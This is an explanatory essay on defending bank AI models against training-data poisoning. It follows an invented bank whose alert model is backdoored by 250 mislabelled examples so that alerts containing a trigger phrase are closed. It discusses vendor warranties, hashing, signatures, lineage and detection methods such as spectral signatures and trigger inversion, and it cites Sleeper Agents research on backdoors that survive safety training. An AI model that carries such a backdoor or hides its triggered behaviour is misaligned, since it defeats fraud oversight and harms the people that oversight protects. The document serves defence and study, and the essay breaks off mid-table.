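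KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the framework, explains how it works. A firm first answers a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages of AI adoption. The number of control objectives that apply ranges from 21 at the lowest stage to all 230 at the highest. The invented bank would probably be at the highest stage, since it trains its own model on sensitive data for a critical function. For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that they work. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* cites objective Manage 3.1.5, which covers monitoring the risks of third-party AI and suppliers' compliance with their contracts.

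The framework's examples of evidence are probably its most useful part, because staff who buy data often don't know what to ask for. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, argues that treating the framework as compliance guidance underrates it, since many of its controls call for evidence that should withstand an audit. KPMG cautions that the examples are illustrative and don't guarantee that regulators will be satisfied. The framework also cites SR 11-7, which US agencies replaced two months after the framework's release. A bank that met every objective would have a thorough record of its questions to the vendor, but would still rely on the vendor for much of the information.

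### Making one sentence checkable

Suppose the vendor offers to sign the sentence "Our training data comes from verified sources." The bank would struggle to show that this was false. A "source" could be the contractor, the individual author or a website. "Verified" could mean that somebody checked a company's registration, a person's identity, a licence to resell the data or the accuracy of the labels. "Our training data" may not include the 4,000 test cases. A more useful version would be longer:

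> The file whose hash appears in Schedule A contains 40,000 examples. For each, we hold a record of who wrote it, which two people labelled it independently, who settled any disagreement, when they did so and which instructions they followed. We or our contractor checked each person's identity before the work began. The bank may choose any 200 examples and inspect their records within ten working days. We make the same commitments for the 4,000 test cases in Schedule B.

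The bank can test every part of this. It computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the one in the schedule. It draws the 200 examples at random itself, so that the vendor cannot choose tidy ones. Staff compare the records with the contractor's login and payment data, and telephone some of the people named. If 2% of the records were missing or invented, the chance that at least one would appear in the sample is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. NIST's profile for generative AI, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Govern 6*, supports this kind of access by advising firms to include contract clauses that let them evaluate a third party's processes.

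Independent labelling by two people also makes the attack harder. If one bribed annotator had marked the 250 alerts "close", an honest colleague would have marked most of them "escalate", and the vendor would have had to explain an unusual cluster of disagreements. The attacker would have to corrupt both annotators or the person who settles disputes. The names, dates and identity checks could then all be genuine, and the bank's inspection would find nothing wrong. If somebody later found a single bad example, the bank could use the records to recheck only what the same people had handled, instead of all 40,000 examples.

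### Bargaining power and Nth parties

Some vendors will refuse to sign anything so specific, and banks say they often cannot insist. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups published in May, sets out the banks' position. The groups drew on a roundtable of banks, current and former regulators, and technology companies including Anthropic. They write that nearly all financial institutions rely on a handful of cloud companies and model developers, and cannot credibly threaten to leave. They argue that supervisors should therefore not penalize a bank for failing to get information that is not commercially obtainable. They add that AI systems can be so opaque that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to fully explain how it developed one.

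They also want supervisors to confirm that a bank's duties extend only to companies it has a contract with. The bank could assess how well its vendor manages subcontractors, and the vendor would pass the same expectations down the chain. But the bank would not have to vet or audit the subcontractors itself. Roundtable participants said that banks would sometimes face legal hurdles in even asking to see a vendor's contracts with its subcontractors.

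In their 2023 guidance on third parties, the US banking agencies say that using them "does not diminish or remove" a bank's duty to operate safely, soundly and in compliance with the law. Banks generally accept this, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, so the dispute is about how much checking the duty requires. When a bank can't get all the information it wants, the agencies say it should document the gap, understand the risk and consider ways to reduce it. They are less clear about subcontractors, but a bank may have to monitor more closely when one is integral to the service. Participants also complained that examiners apply the guidance differently from one agency or region to another.

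The complaint about bargaining power is convincing when the supplier is a large cloud provider or a leading model developer, but less so when it is a small firm that sells labelled alerts and needs banks as customers. The groups say smaller technology vendors present another obstacle, because they often don't know what banks are required to ask. A bank that uses an open-weight base model may have nobody to bargain with, since it downloads the model under a standard licence that typically disclaims any warranty.

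The groups' proposal on Nth parties leaves a gap at the annotators' employer, where the malicious author works. The bank would review the vendor's programme for managing contractors and the vendor would review the contractor, so the bank would end up with the vendor's statement about the contractor's statement. A bank cannot realistically audit every subcontractor of every supplier, but for a dataset that will shape an important model, it could reasonably require the vendor to name its contractors, seek consent before changing them and secure access to their records.

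The groups represent firms that would bear the cost of wider duties, but some of their proposals would strengthen checks. They suggest that banks report vendors that refuse to provide necessary information. Agencies could use these reports to decide which vendors to examine directly under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them inspect companies that serve banks. The groups also want agencies to keep detailed guidance, because banks cite it when a vendor resists. One participant said that changes such as excluding generative AI from SR 26-2 could weaken a bank's bargaining position.

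They would also rely less on paperwork before launch and more on continuous monitoring and "circuit breakers", controls that let a bank isolate a failing system and switch to a backup. For the alert model, the backup would be investigators reading every case. Switching would limit the damage once somebody suspected tampering, but a rarely triggered backdoor might never arouse suspicion.

### When an honest vendor is wrong

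The main objection to attestations is that a vendor can honestly attest to poisoned data. If nobody at the vendor knows about the 250 poisoned examples, its staff answer the questionnaire honestly, its officer signs the warranty in good faith and the auditor finds the controls working. *Poisoning the well*, a set of conference slides, describes an invented case in which a bank fine-tunes a model on a vendor's compliance questions and answers. Someone has compromised 3% of the dataset to teach the model, falsely, that transfers under $10,000 need no identity checks. A vendor unaware of the compromise could attest to that dataset in good faith.

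Defenders of attestations can argue that a signed statement is worth having even if it does not detect poisoning, because it settles in advance who pays and who must report a problem. Whether it does so depends heavily on the wording. If the vendor warrants that "to its knowledge" the data contains no malicious examples, then a vendor deceived by its contractor has kept its promise, and the bank bears the loss. Without that qualifier, the vendor is liable whether it knew or not, which gives it a reason to vet contractors and pay for a second annotator.

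Vendors may resist such terms. The National Law Review notes that warranties about AI models are hard to draft because the models are opaque, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail. A warranty of accuracy might be easier to agree on, and the bank could enforce it without proving that anyone acted maliciously. However, a warranty that 99% of the labels are correct would still allow 400 wrong ones in the batch, more than the 250 needed for the backdoor.

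Vendors most readily offer indemnity for intellectual property claims, which may not cover tampering. FINOS's *Legal and Contractual Frameworks for AI Systems* advises banks to seek information about training data, negotiate warranties and limits on liability, and set deadlines for reporting security incidents, but its questions about indemnity concern copyright and other intellectual property. According to Fintech News Singapore, a handbook from Singapore's Project MindForge describes vendors that decline to explain how they trained a model and offer to cover intellectual property claims instead. The handbook treats this cover as a limited line of defence. Such cover would pay nothing for a backdoor.

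Even a warranty that covers tampering may be worth little if the contract caps damages at the price of the data. If the invented bank paid $300,000 for its alerts, it could recover at most that amount, which would be small compared with the cost of a money-laundering investigation.

Prompt notice has more practical value. If a vendor discovers an intruder or dismisses an annotator for selling labels, a 48-hour notice deadline in the contract would let the bank soon stop closing alerts automatically and start looking for the affected examples. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, has had a breach. But lawyers often write notice clauses with leaks in mind. If the contract defines an incident as unauthorized disclosure, a vendor could find altered labels and owe the bank no notice. The clause should also cover unauthorized changes, bind the contractors and stay in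 force for as long as the bank uses the model. Even then, the vendor can't give notice until someone discovers the tampering, and in the spring orchard case the annotator who planted the examples has good reason to keep quiet.

If the bank did find the 250 examples and made a claim, the vendor's first defence would be that the examples were not in the file it sent. An insider at the bank could have added them afterwards. To rebut that defence, the bank would need the file exactly as it arrived and a record of its contents at delivery that the vendor could not dispute.

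## The view that data should be tracked and signed

If the vendor had signed a hash of its file on the day of delivery, the bank could settle in minutes the argument over who added the 250 examples. It would compute the hash of the copy it kept and compare it with the signed value. If the two matched and the copy contained the examples, the examples came from the vendor. If only the file used in training contained them, the bank would have to look for the person responsible among its own staff.

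People who favour tracking and signing want a signed hash of each file at every step, from the annotator's first draft to the finished weights. A hash identifies one particular file, unlike a vendor's account of its controls, and a program can check it in seconds each time someone opens the file. A small bank can run the check as easily as a large one. Signing also commits the vendor in advance, because it has no practical way to produce a different file that matches the hash.

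The NSA and its partners officially took this view in their May 2025 guidance. The agencies want the original data to be signed and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. This advice explicitly covers fine-tuning. They also advise organizations to keep the data in a signed database that accepts additions but no silent changes, and to check the database's certificate whenever a training run reads from it. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database.

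### What a missing hash permits

Part of the guidance draws on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied ten public image datasets that are lists of web addresses and measured how much of each an attacker could control by buying expired domains. For $60 a year, the researchers could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images.

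To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each list. They logged the requests and sent back an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or one in 400,000. In 60% of attempts, the model trained on that copy put a chosen picture in the category the attacker wanted. They looked for signs that someone had already made such an attack and found none.

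The researchers proposed that maintainers publish a hash of every image, so that download software could discard any image that no longer matched its hash. Six of the datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes. Two older face datasets did have hashes, but almost none of the download scripts checked them.

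Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the rest had probably changed harmlessly, such as when a website resized them, but a resized picture fails a hash check just as a poisoned one does. The invented bank has an easier task because it buys one complete file, which nobody has a good reason to change in transit.

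### How lineage tools trace a model to its inputs

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where the file came from or which models used it. Lineage tools collect that information automatically from the programs that process the data.

OpenLineage is an open standard for these records. Its three basic objects are a job, which is a program that processes data; a run, which is one execution of the job; and a dataset. When a run starts, software attached to the processing system sends a message with the job's name, a unique number for the run, and the names of the datasets it reads and writes. It sends another when the run finishes or fails. Optional fields can hold details such as the version of the code or which input columns produced each output column. Some lineage tools also read a database's query log to work out which tables each query used.

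A server collects the messages and joins them into a graph, linking two jobs whenever one reads a dataset that the other wrote. For the invented bank's alert model, the messages might describe five jobs.

| Job | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Vendor's file on the hosting platform | vendor-raw |
| Convert | vendor-raw | vendor-clean |
| Export | Investigators' case system | bank-alerts |
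| Mix | vendor-clean, bank-alerts | training-set |
| Fine-tune | training-set, base model | alert-model |

A validator can trace alert-model backwards to training-set and the base model, and then trace training-set to vendor-clean and bank-alerts. The trace ends at files that no recorded job produced, such as the vendor's file on the hosting platform. The validator can also work forwards from vendor-raw to list every model that used it, which is useful if the vendor later reports a problem.

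These records are less informative about free text. If a job adds up payments, a lineage tool can read the formula and show which columns went into the total. But an alert's description is a single text field, and the tool records only that the description in training-set came from the one in vendor-raw. That record would look the same if the conversion program had inserted "spring orchard renewal" into 250 descriptions. According to Solidatus' *Why banks can’t meet modern regulations without data lineage*, a 2024 European Central Bank guide requires lineage for each data attribute. Even then, the whole description would count as one attribute.

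Manual edits may leave no record. An analyst could export vendor-clean to a spreadsheet, change some labels and upload the result under the same name. Because no job would run, no software would send a message and the graph would not change. Deloitte's *BCBS 239 Benchmark Survey 2026* (2026), which covers more than 50 mostly large banks, found that many lack detailed lineage for spreadsheets and other tools that staff build themselves.

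The lineage graph for outside data starts when the bank downloads the data, so it leaves out the earlier work of the author, the annotators and the contractor. A vendor could send its own lineage messages, but the bank would have little more reason to believe them than the vendor's written statements.

### Thirteen years of BCBS 239

Banks were trying to document lineage long before they fine-tuned language models. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that their computer systems were not good enough to manage financial risk properly. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, responded with BCBS 239, a set of principles for collecting and reporting data about risk. It gave the most important banks three years to comply. The principles were written for figures such as a bank's total exposure to one borrower,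 but Crisanto and colleagues call them a key reference for data management in AI too. Banks' compliance so far is a useful guide to how well they can trace data through their own systems.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covers 31 global banks as of June 2022. Supervisors rated each bank from 1 to 4 on every principle. Only two banks complied fully with all the principles, and no principle had full compliance from every bank. Most banks were at least "largely compliant", but several lacked complete data lineage, which made it harder to find defects in their data. The Committee's explanations included fragmented old systems, manual processes, and boards that gave the work too little money and attention.

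Progress had also nearly stopped. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, reports that the average score rose by 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022. Tougher supervision may explain some of the slowdown, because supervisors who inspect more closely find more weaknesses.

No newer count is directly comparable with two in 31. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, includes no ratings but describes lineage as a continuing challenge because banks have old systems, scattered data and flows that keep changing. In a survey of European banks by the consultancy BearingPoint, which Business Wire published in June 2026, 18% reported full implementation of BCBS 239 and 24% reported extensive lineage documentation for their regulatory reporting.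 These figures are self-reported and come from a different group of banks, so they are not evidence that compliance has tripled.

Other recent evidence suggests slow progress. Deloitte found that most banks now aim for lineage from the final report back to the source systems, though the depth of what they have built varies. WatersTechnology's *Banks hate data lineage, but regulators keep demanding it* reports that lineage came last when ten banks ranked their progress in automating different areas of data management. Solidatus' *Your BCBS 239 evidence expires the day you file it* argues that automated scanners stop at old systems they cannot read, so the lineage a bank files may be accurate but incomplete. Solidatus sells lineage software and so has an interest in the problem, but the Basel Committee's newsletter also mentions old systems. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro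 area's largest banks, has included weak data aggregation and risk reporting in its priorities for 2026 to 2028.

Many banks cannot fully trace numbers through their own systems, so they may struggle to trace text through three other companies. However, a fine-tuning pipeline is a much smaller problem than a global bank's risk reporting. The invented bank's pipeline has five jobs, all new, and its engineers can make each one send lineage messages from the start. At this stage, the 60,000 in-house alerts are likely to cause more trouble than the vendor's file because they come from a case system that may be decades old.

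### Hashing 40,000 records

Lineage tools normally identify a dataset by its name and location, so the lineage graph stays the same if an intruder replaces the contents of the vendor-clean dataset. Adding a hash of the contents to each record makes the replacement detectable, because the hash changes when the contents do.

SHA-256, the hash function that Carlini and colleagues recommend, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A single hash of the vendor's file would reveal any change to it. But the bank would have to produce all 40,000 alerts to prove that any one of them was in the file.

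A Merkle tree avoids this. Take a batch of only four alerts, A, B, C and D, where C is the café owner's. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end. The vendor hashes each alert, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

- H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D)
- P = H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) and Q = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))
- Root = H(P ‖ Q)

To prove that C was in the batch, someone needs to supply only C, H(D) and P. The checker hashes C, joins the result to H(D) and hashes them to get Q, then joins P and Q and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root that the vendor signed, C was in the batch exactly as shown. Changing C's label from "escalate" to "close" would change the final hash.

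For 40,000 alerts, the tree needs 16 rounds of pairing, because 15 rounds can cover only 32,768 alerts and 16 can cover 65,536. The proof for any one alert is at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. The bank could show a regulator the 250 poisoned examples and prove that each was in the vendor's delivery, without revealing the other 39,750, which the bank's licence might forbid it to share. Each contractor could also build and sign its own branch of the tree, so that the root covered a record of who supplied what.

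A label has only two possible values, so an outsider who knew an alert's text and its hash could work out the label by trying both. The vendor can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. The bank's conversion program changes every record, which gives the converted file a different root. The bank should keep both roots and a hash of the program. A validator can then rerun the program on the original file and confirm that the output has the second root. This check works for a program that rearranges fields, but it may fail if the bank uses a language model to rewrite the text, because such a model can give a different output each time.

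### Signatures and append-only logs

An intruder who can swap the vendor's file on a hosting platform can probably also replace the hash displayed there. A digital signature lets the bank detect the swap. The vendor keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the root, and the bank's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the root. The intruder cannot compute a valid signature for a different root without the private key.

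The bank still has to know that the public key belongs to the vendor. The NSA guidance recommends using certificate authorities, which are organizations that confirm who holds a key. It also recommends signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, which is sensible for records that a bank may need in a dispute years later.

In a full version of the agencies' scheme, the author would sign the café owner's alert, each annotator would sign a label, and the vendor would sign the root. The bank would sign the converted file and then the mixed one, and the fine-tuning program would start only if every signature was valid. If an employee added 250 examples after the last signature, that check would fail. The scheme would not stop an employee authorized to sign the final file, so the bank should require a second person's signature.

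A signature identifies the key used to sign the data, but doesn't prove who used it. If a contractor's annotators share one login, their signatures identify only the group. If an intruder steals the vendor's key, anything they sign looks genuine until the vendor discovers the theft and cancels the key.

A key holder can also sign two versions of the same dataset, perhaps a clean one for an auditor and a poisoned one for the bank, and both signatures would be valid. An append-only log makes this harder to hide. The log's operator adds every signed root to a list and builds a Merkle tree over the list. Anyone who saved yesterday's root of the list can ask for a short proof that today's list begins with the same entries. An operator who had deleted or altered any of those entries could not produce the proof.

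Websites already depend on public logs, called certificate transparency logs, which help people notice when an authority issues a certificate to an impostor. Carlini and colleagues propose a similar log for datasets, so that a compromised maintainer could not quietly send different data to different users. The log would work well for a popular dataset, because users could compare entries, but less well for a batch of alerts that a vendor made for a single bank, since no other customer would know what the entry should be.

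The NSA and its partners recommend a log inside the organization as well, so that no single party can change data undetected. A bank that ran its log alone would not meet this goal, because the administrator could rebuild the log from scratch. Sending each day's root to an outside auditor would fix the problem at almost no cost. The agencies acknowledge that organizations may sometimes have to delete old material. A log that stores only hashes makes this easier, because the bank can delete a customer's record and keep the hash.

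### A list of the model's parts

An AI bill of materials is a single machine-readable list of the hashes, signatures and lineage for a bank's datasets, base model and training software. The two best-known formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for listing software components, and their developers later extended them to cover models and datasets.

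For the alert model, the list might include the base model's publisher, version and hash, the root of the vendor's 40,000 examples, the root of the 60,000 in-house ones, and the version of each software library. SPDX links a model to its training data and its test data in different ways, so a program could check whether the same file was used for both.

The format is most useful when a bank has many models. If the vendor warned that an intruder had altered a batch, the bank could search every list for that batch's root and find the affected models the same day. Without the lists, the bank would have to ask each team what data they had used, and some of the people who knew might have left.

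However, whoever writes the list can leave things out, and many of the fields about data are optional. A validator can confirm that a listed file exists and matches its hash, but not that the training run used the file or that it used nothing else. An insider could train the model on 100,250 examples and list only the clean 100,000.

### Proving which data produced a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make the link between a dataset and a model's weights checkable, a goal they call "proof-of-training-data". A prover, who trained the model, claims that its weights came from a particular dataset. A verifier should, with high probability, accept the claim if it is true and reject it if it is false, even when the prover has had plenty of time and computing power to prepare a lie.

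The prover hands over the dataset, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The prover must also have followed a rule about randomness. Training software uses a starting number, called a seed, to choose the initial weights and shuffle the examples. Under the rule, the seed s depends on the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

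Here d₁ … dₙ are the examples and r is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose. Changing one letter of one example changes s, which puts all the examples in a new order. So a prover who trained on one dataset cannot simply present another afterwards, because the second dataset would have produced a different order, and the checkpoints contain traces of the order actually used in training.

To find these traces, the verifier measures how well each checkpoint has memorized an example d:

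M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a text, so M is high when the model predicts d unusually well. In the experiments, M for an example was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then gradually fell. If the prover claims to have trained the model on 5,000 particular alerts between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, M for those alerts should jump at the eighth. The verifier can test this on about 1% of the examples.

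The verifier can also repeat part of the training, starting from one checkpoint and using the claimed examples, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two will differ slightly even when the claim is true, because hardware arithmetic varies between runs, so the verifier has to allow a small difference.

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on checkpoints from other models with up to a billion. The methods could detect a prover who joined two separate training runs, invented some of the checkpoints, or skipped part of the data. The new tests added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches of training that the verifier repeats. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat those stretches.

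But the authors acknowledge that the method cannot yet detect a backdoor. The memorization test cannot reveal undeclared examples, because the verifier does not know what to test for. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal them, but only if the verifier picks the right stretch and their effect is large enough to notice. Suppose the invented bank's training run had 20 stretches and an insider put all 250 undeclared examples into one of them. A verifier who repeated two stretches at random would have a 10% chance of picking it. If the insider spread the examples evenly, each stretch would contain only 12 or 13, and their effect could be too small to distinguish from hardware variations.

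The bank's validators could check its own fine-tuning more simply by repeating it from the signed files. Choi and colleagues reject repeating an entire training run because a government that did this for every large model would need as much computing power as all the developers together, but fine-tuning on 100,000 short alerts takes much less. The validators could then put their own copy into service and discard the first, so they would not need to judge whether small differences between the two models had an innocent cause.

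They could not do the same for the base model, because its developer would have to disclose the training data and code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying training data as an open problem and notes that disclosure on this scale could threaten security and intellectual property. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist before training starts. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, so the method would not cover an important part of how many base models are made.

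Two other approaches would let a developer keep its data secret. One is a zero-knowledge proof of training, in which the developer publishes hashes of the data and the weights, with a mathematical proof that the stated training program produces those weights from that data. The proof reveals nothing else. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of a whole training run impractically slow. Cryptographers have since built systems specifically for training, but the early ones handled models far smaller than the language models banks use.

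Hardware attestation is closer to practical use. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make processors that can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A training program inside the enclave could then compute the root of its dataset, train the model and issue a signed record linking the root to the hashes of the base model, the program and the new weights. Unlike the statistical tests, this record would expose even one undeclared example, because the extra example would change the root.

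The bank would need specialized machines and engineering work to do this, and encrypting data as it moves between chips would slow processing somewhat. The bank would also have to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have broken the protection of several generations of enclaves, and an attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its records. The NSA guidance recommends secure enclaves for processing data but does not explain how to use them to prove what a model trained on.

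### When the poison comes before the signature

None of these records would have kept the spring orchard examples out of the model. The annotator would have signed them with a genuine key, every later signature would have been valid, and an enclave would have correctly recorded that the model was trained on this file. The hashes would also have protected the poisoned examples from alteration, just as they protected the legitimate ones.

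Wikipedia has the same weakness on a larger scale. It publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could edit an article shortly before the software copied it, so that the malicious text entered the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the website. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as bans on the attacker's accounts. Checking a downloaded snapshot against its hash would not reveal the malicious text, because the text was already in the snapshot when the hash was computed.

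The researchers suggested delaying publication to allow time for corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism removed in time from 50% to 90%. The delay works for Wikipedia because volunteers constantly check edits. A bank could also hold a purchased dataset for a few weeks before using it, but perhaps nobody reads a vendor's file again after delivery.

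The NSA guidance does not claim that signatures establish honesty. It tells buyers to check as far as possible that a dataset contains nothing malicious before they sign it on arrival. It also asks suppliers to certify that their data is free of *known* compromises, which an honest vendor could do for the spring orchard file.

Supporters of signing reply that the records are most valuable after someone discovers an attack. Suppose an investigator notices, nine months after launch, that the model closed an obviously suspicious alert, and a colleague connects the closure to the payment reference. A search finds the phrase in 250 training examples, all signed by the same annotator, who labelled 2,300 of the vendor's 40,000 alerts. If relabelling takes three minutes per alert, the bank could redo those 2,300 in 115 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for all 40,000. Or it could drop them and retrain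 on the remaining 97,700 examples.

The bank's bills of materials would show which other models used the batch, and the vendor could warn every customer whose file had the same root. If the trigger were a topic or writing style that no search could find, the bank could also use the signatures to remove everything the suspected annotator had handled, without identifying the poisoned examples.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on preparation. The bank must have kept the original base model, because further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor from the current weights. It also needs a log of the model's past decisions, so that investigators can reopen alerts the model wrongly closed. If the attacker used several stolen accounts, removing one annotator's work would leave some of the poisoned data behind. The signatures also didn't prompt the investigation. The file passed every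 check for nine months, and the bank found the backdoor only because an investigator happened to read the right alert.

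## The view that data and models must be inspected for backdoors

For nine months, the model kept closing alerts it should have escalated, even though every signature on the spring orchard file was valid. People who hold the third view would expect this, because records only show who handled a file. A backdoor is a behavior of the model, and only examining the examples or the trained model can give direct evidence of it.

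All five routes for tampering end in the weights of the finished model. A bank that could reliably inspect those weights could detect tampering without knowing whether the culprit was an annotator, an intruder at the vendor or one of its own employees, and without relying on any of them to tell the truth. It could also check a base model whose developer discloses nothing about the training. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, concentrated on finished models because many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little of how they were made. Inspection may also reveal shortcuts the model learned by accident, such as closing any alert about school fees, which would not appear in any provenance record.

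The argument is hard to fault, but it is unclear whether anyone can inspect a dataset or a language model well enough to find a backdoor.

### Filtering the fine-tuning examples

The invented bank has its 100,000 fine-tuning examples, so it can start by inspecting them. General-purpose safety filters are little use for this because they look for toxic or dangerous text, and a mislabelled alert contains neither.

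Duplicate filters catch an attacker who reuses the same text. The filter splits each text into overlapping three-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences two texts share by the number that appear in either. If someone pasted the same alert 250 times with small changes, the copies would score close to 1. But if the attacker wrote 250 different alerts of 120 words each, two of them might share only the sequence "spring orchard renewal". Each alert has 118 sequences, so the pair would score 1/235, or about 0.4%, which is too low for any sensible filter to remove them.

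Outlier filters look for examples that are unlike the rest. One kind uses a language model to flag words that make a sentence much less probable. This works on a nonsense string in ordinary prose, but it is poorly suited to payment references, because legitimate ones are often just as odd.

A simple count would probably do better. Suppose 80,000 of the bank's 100,000 examples have the label "close". For every short phrase, a program can count how many of the alerts containing it have that label. If labels had nothing to do with phrases, the chance that 250 alerts with the same phrase would all be labelled "close" would be 0.8²⁵⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. The trigger phrase would rank near the top, but so would "payroll" and other phrases that honest investigators nearly always close, and somebody would have to read the alerts to tell them apart. This check costs little, and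 any bank that buys labelled text should run it. It fails when the trigger is a topic or an emotional style, because no particular phrase has to recur.

### Spectral signatures

To find triggers that no word count would reveal, a bank can examine how a model represents the examples internally. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) proposed the best-known method. Before a model picks a label, it turns each example into a long list of numbers, called a representation. If a trigger makes the model choose "close", the representations of the triggered examples should share a feature that the clean ones lack.

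The bank first trains a model on the suspect data, then takes all n examples with the label "close". Write rᵢ for the representation of example i and r̄ for the average of all n. Each example gets an outlier score:

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here v is the unit vector along which the representations vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are rᵢ − r̄). An example scores high if it lies far from the average along v. The bank removes the highest scorers and trains a new model on the rest. If the bank thinks at most a share ε of the examples are poisoned, the paper recommends removing 1.5 times that share. For 250 suspected examples, the bank would remove 375, and most of the extra 125 would be harmless.

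The method worked well on standard image datasets, but it needs poisoned examples that are numerous or distinctive enough to determine v. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction and ε is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. For this guarantee to apply in a class where 5% of the examples are poisoned, the distance must be at least about 11σ. The spring orchard examples are one in 320 of the bank's "close" examples, so the distance for them must be at least about 44σ.

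This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work with a smaller gap. But a bank's data has large natural divisions, such as between personal and business accounts, and one of these could easily determine v instead. The highest scores would then go to unusual but honest customers. A related method, which clusters each label's representations and treats a small, tight cluster as suspicious, has much the same weakness.

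### Tracing a decision back to the data

If an investigator has already found one alert that the model wrongly closed, the bank can ask which training examples taught it to do so. This is called training-data attribution. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, give a fairly simple version. For a training example z and a puzzling decision z′, the influence of z is approximately

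I(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′)

The sum runs over saved checkpoints of the model. At checkpoint t, θₜ are the weights, ηₜ is the training step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction of weight change that most increases the loss on an example. When the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, a training step that lowered the loss on z also tended to lower it on z′. The bank computes I for all 100,000 examples and reads those with the highest values.

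For the spring orchard model, many of the top-scoring examples should contain the phrase, and the bank could confirm the finding by retraining without them. Attribution would be even more useful if the trigger were a writing style, since the bank would have no phrase to search for. But the scores are approximate, and the method needs a bad decision to start from, so it is suited to investigating a backdoor that someone already suspects.

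### Inspecting the finished model

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, prompted much of the work on inspecting language models. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger looks entirely harmless and that the models pass standard safety evaluations. The backdoors also survived further safety training. Reese and colleagues note that training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more exactly, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The study showed that a bank cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove such a backdoor, though it was not evidence that anyone had planted one in a real product.

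Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from the harm. Take a set S of alerts that deserve escalation. A program searches for a string t that makes this value as small as possible:

L(t) = −(1/|S|) Σ log p_θ("close" | x + t), summed over the alerts x in S

In a clean model, no short string should make nearly all of these alerts close. A program searching for a trigger in an image can adjust each pixel slightly and keep the changes that help, but it cannot gradually change one word into another. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 33 trillion possible three-token strings, so the program needs a way to narrow the search. The searcher must also guess what the attacker wanted, which is easy for the alert model because a launderer gains only from closed alerts.

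Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. A program computes statistics from each layer's weights, such as their average, largest values and singular values. A classifier trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to classify the new one. The method is fast, but it requires a supply of known models. It is easier when the inspector has the clean model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, because the inspector can then examine just the difference between the two sets of weights, which is much smaller.

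Activation probes check the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a model computes as it reads a text. The simplest probe takes the average activations for inputs that contain the backdoor's trigger, subtracts the average for ordinary inputs, and uses the result as a direction w. For a new input with activations h, a high value of w · h suggests that the trigger may be present. A bank could run the probe on every live alert and send the suspicious ones to an investigator, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

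Most of these methods require the model's files, but many banks use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's machines and returns only its answers.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Own copy of an open-weight model | Hosted model |
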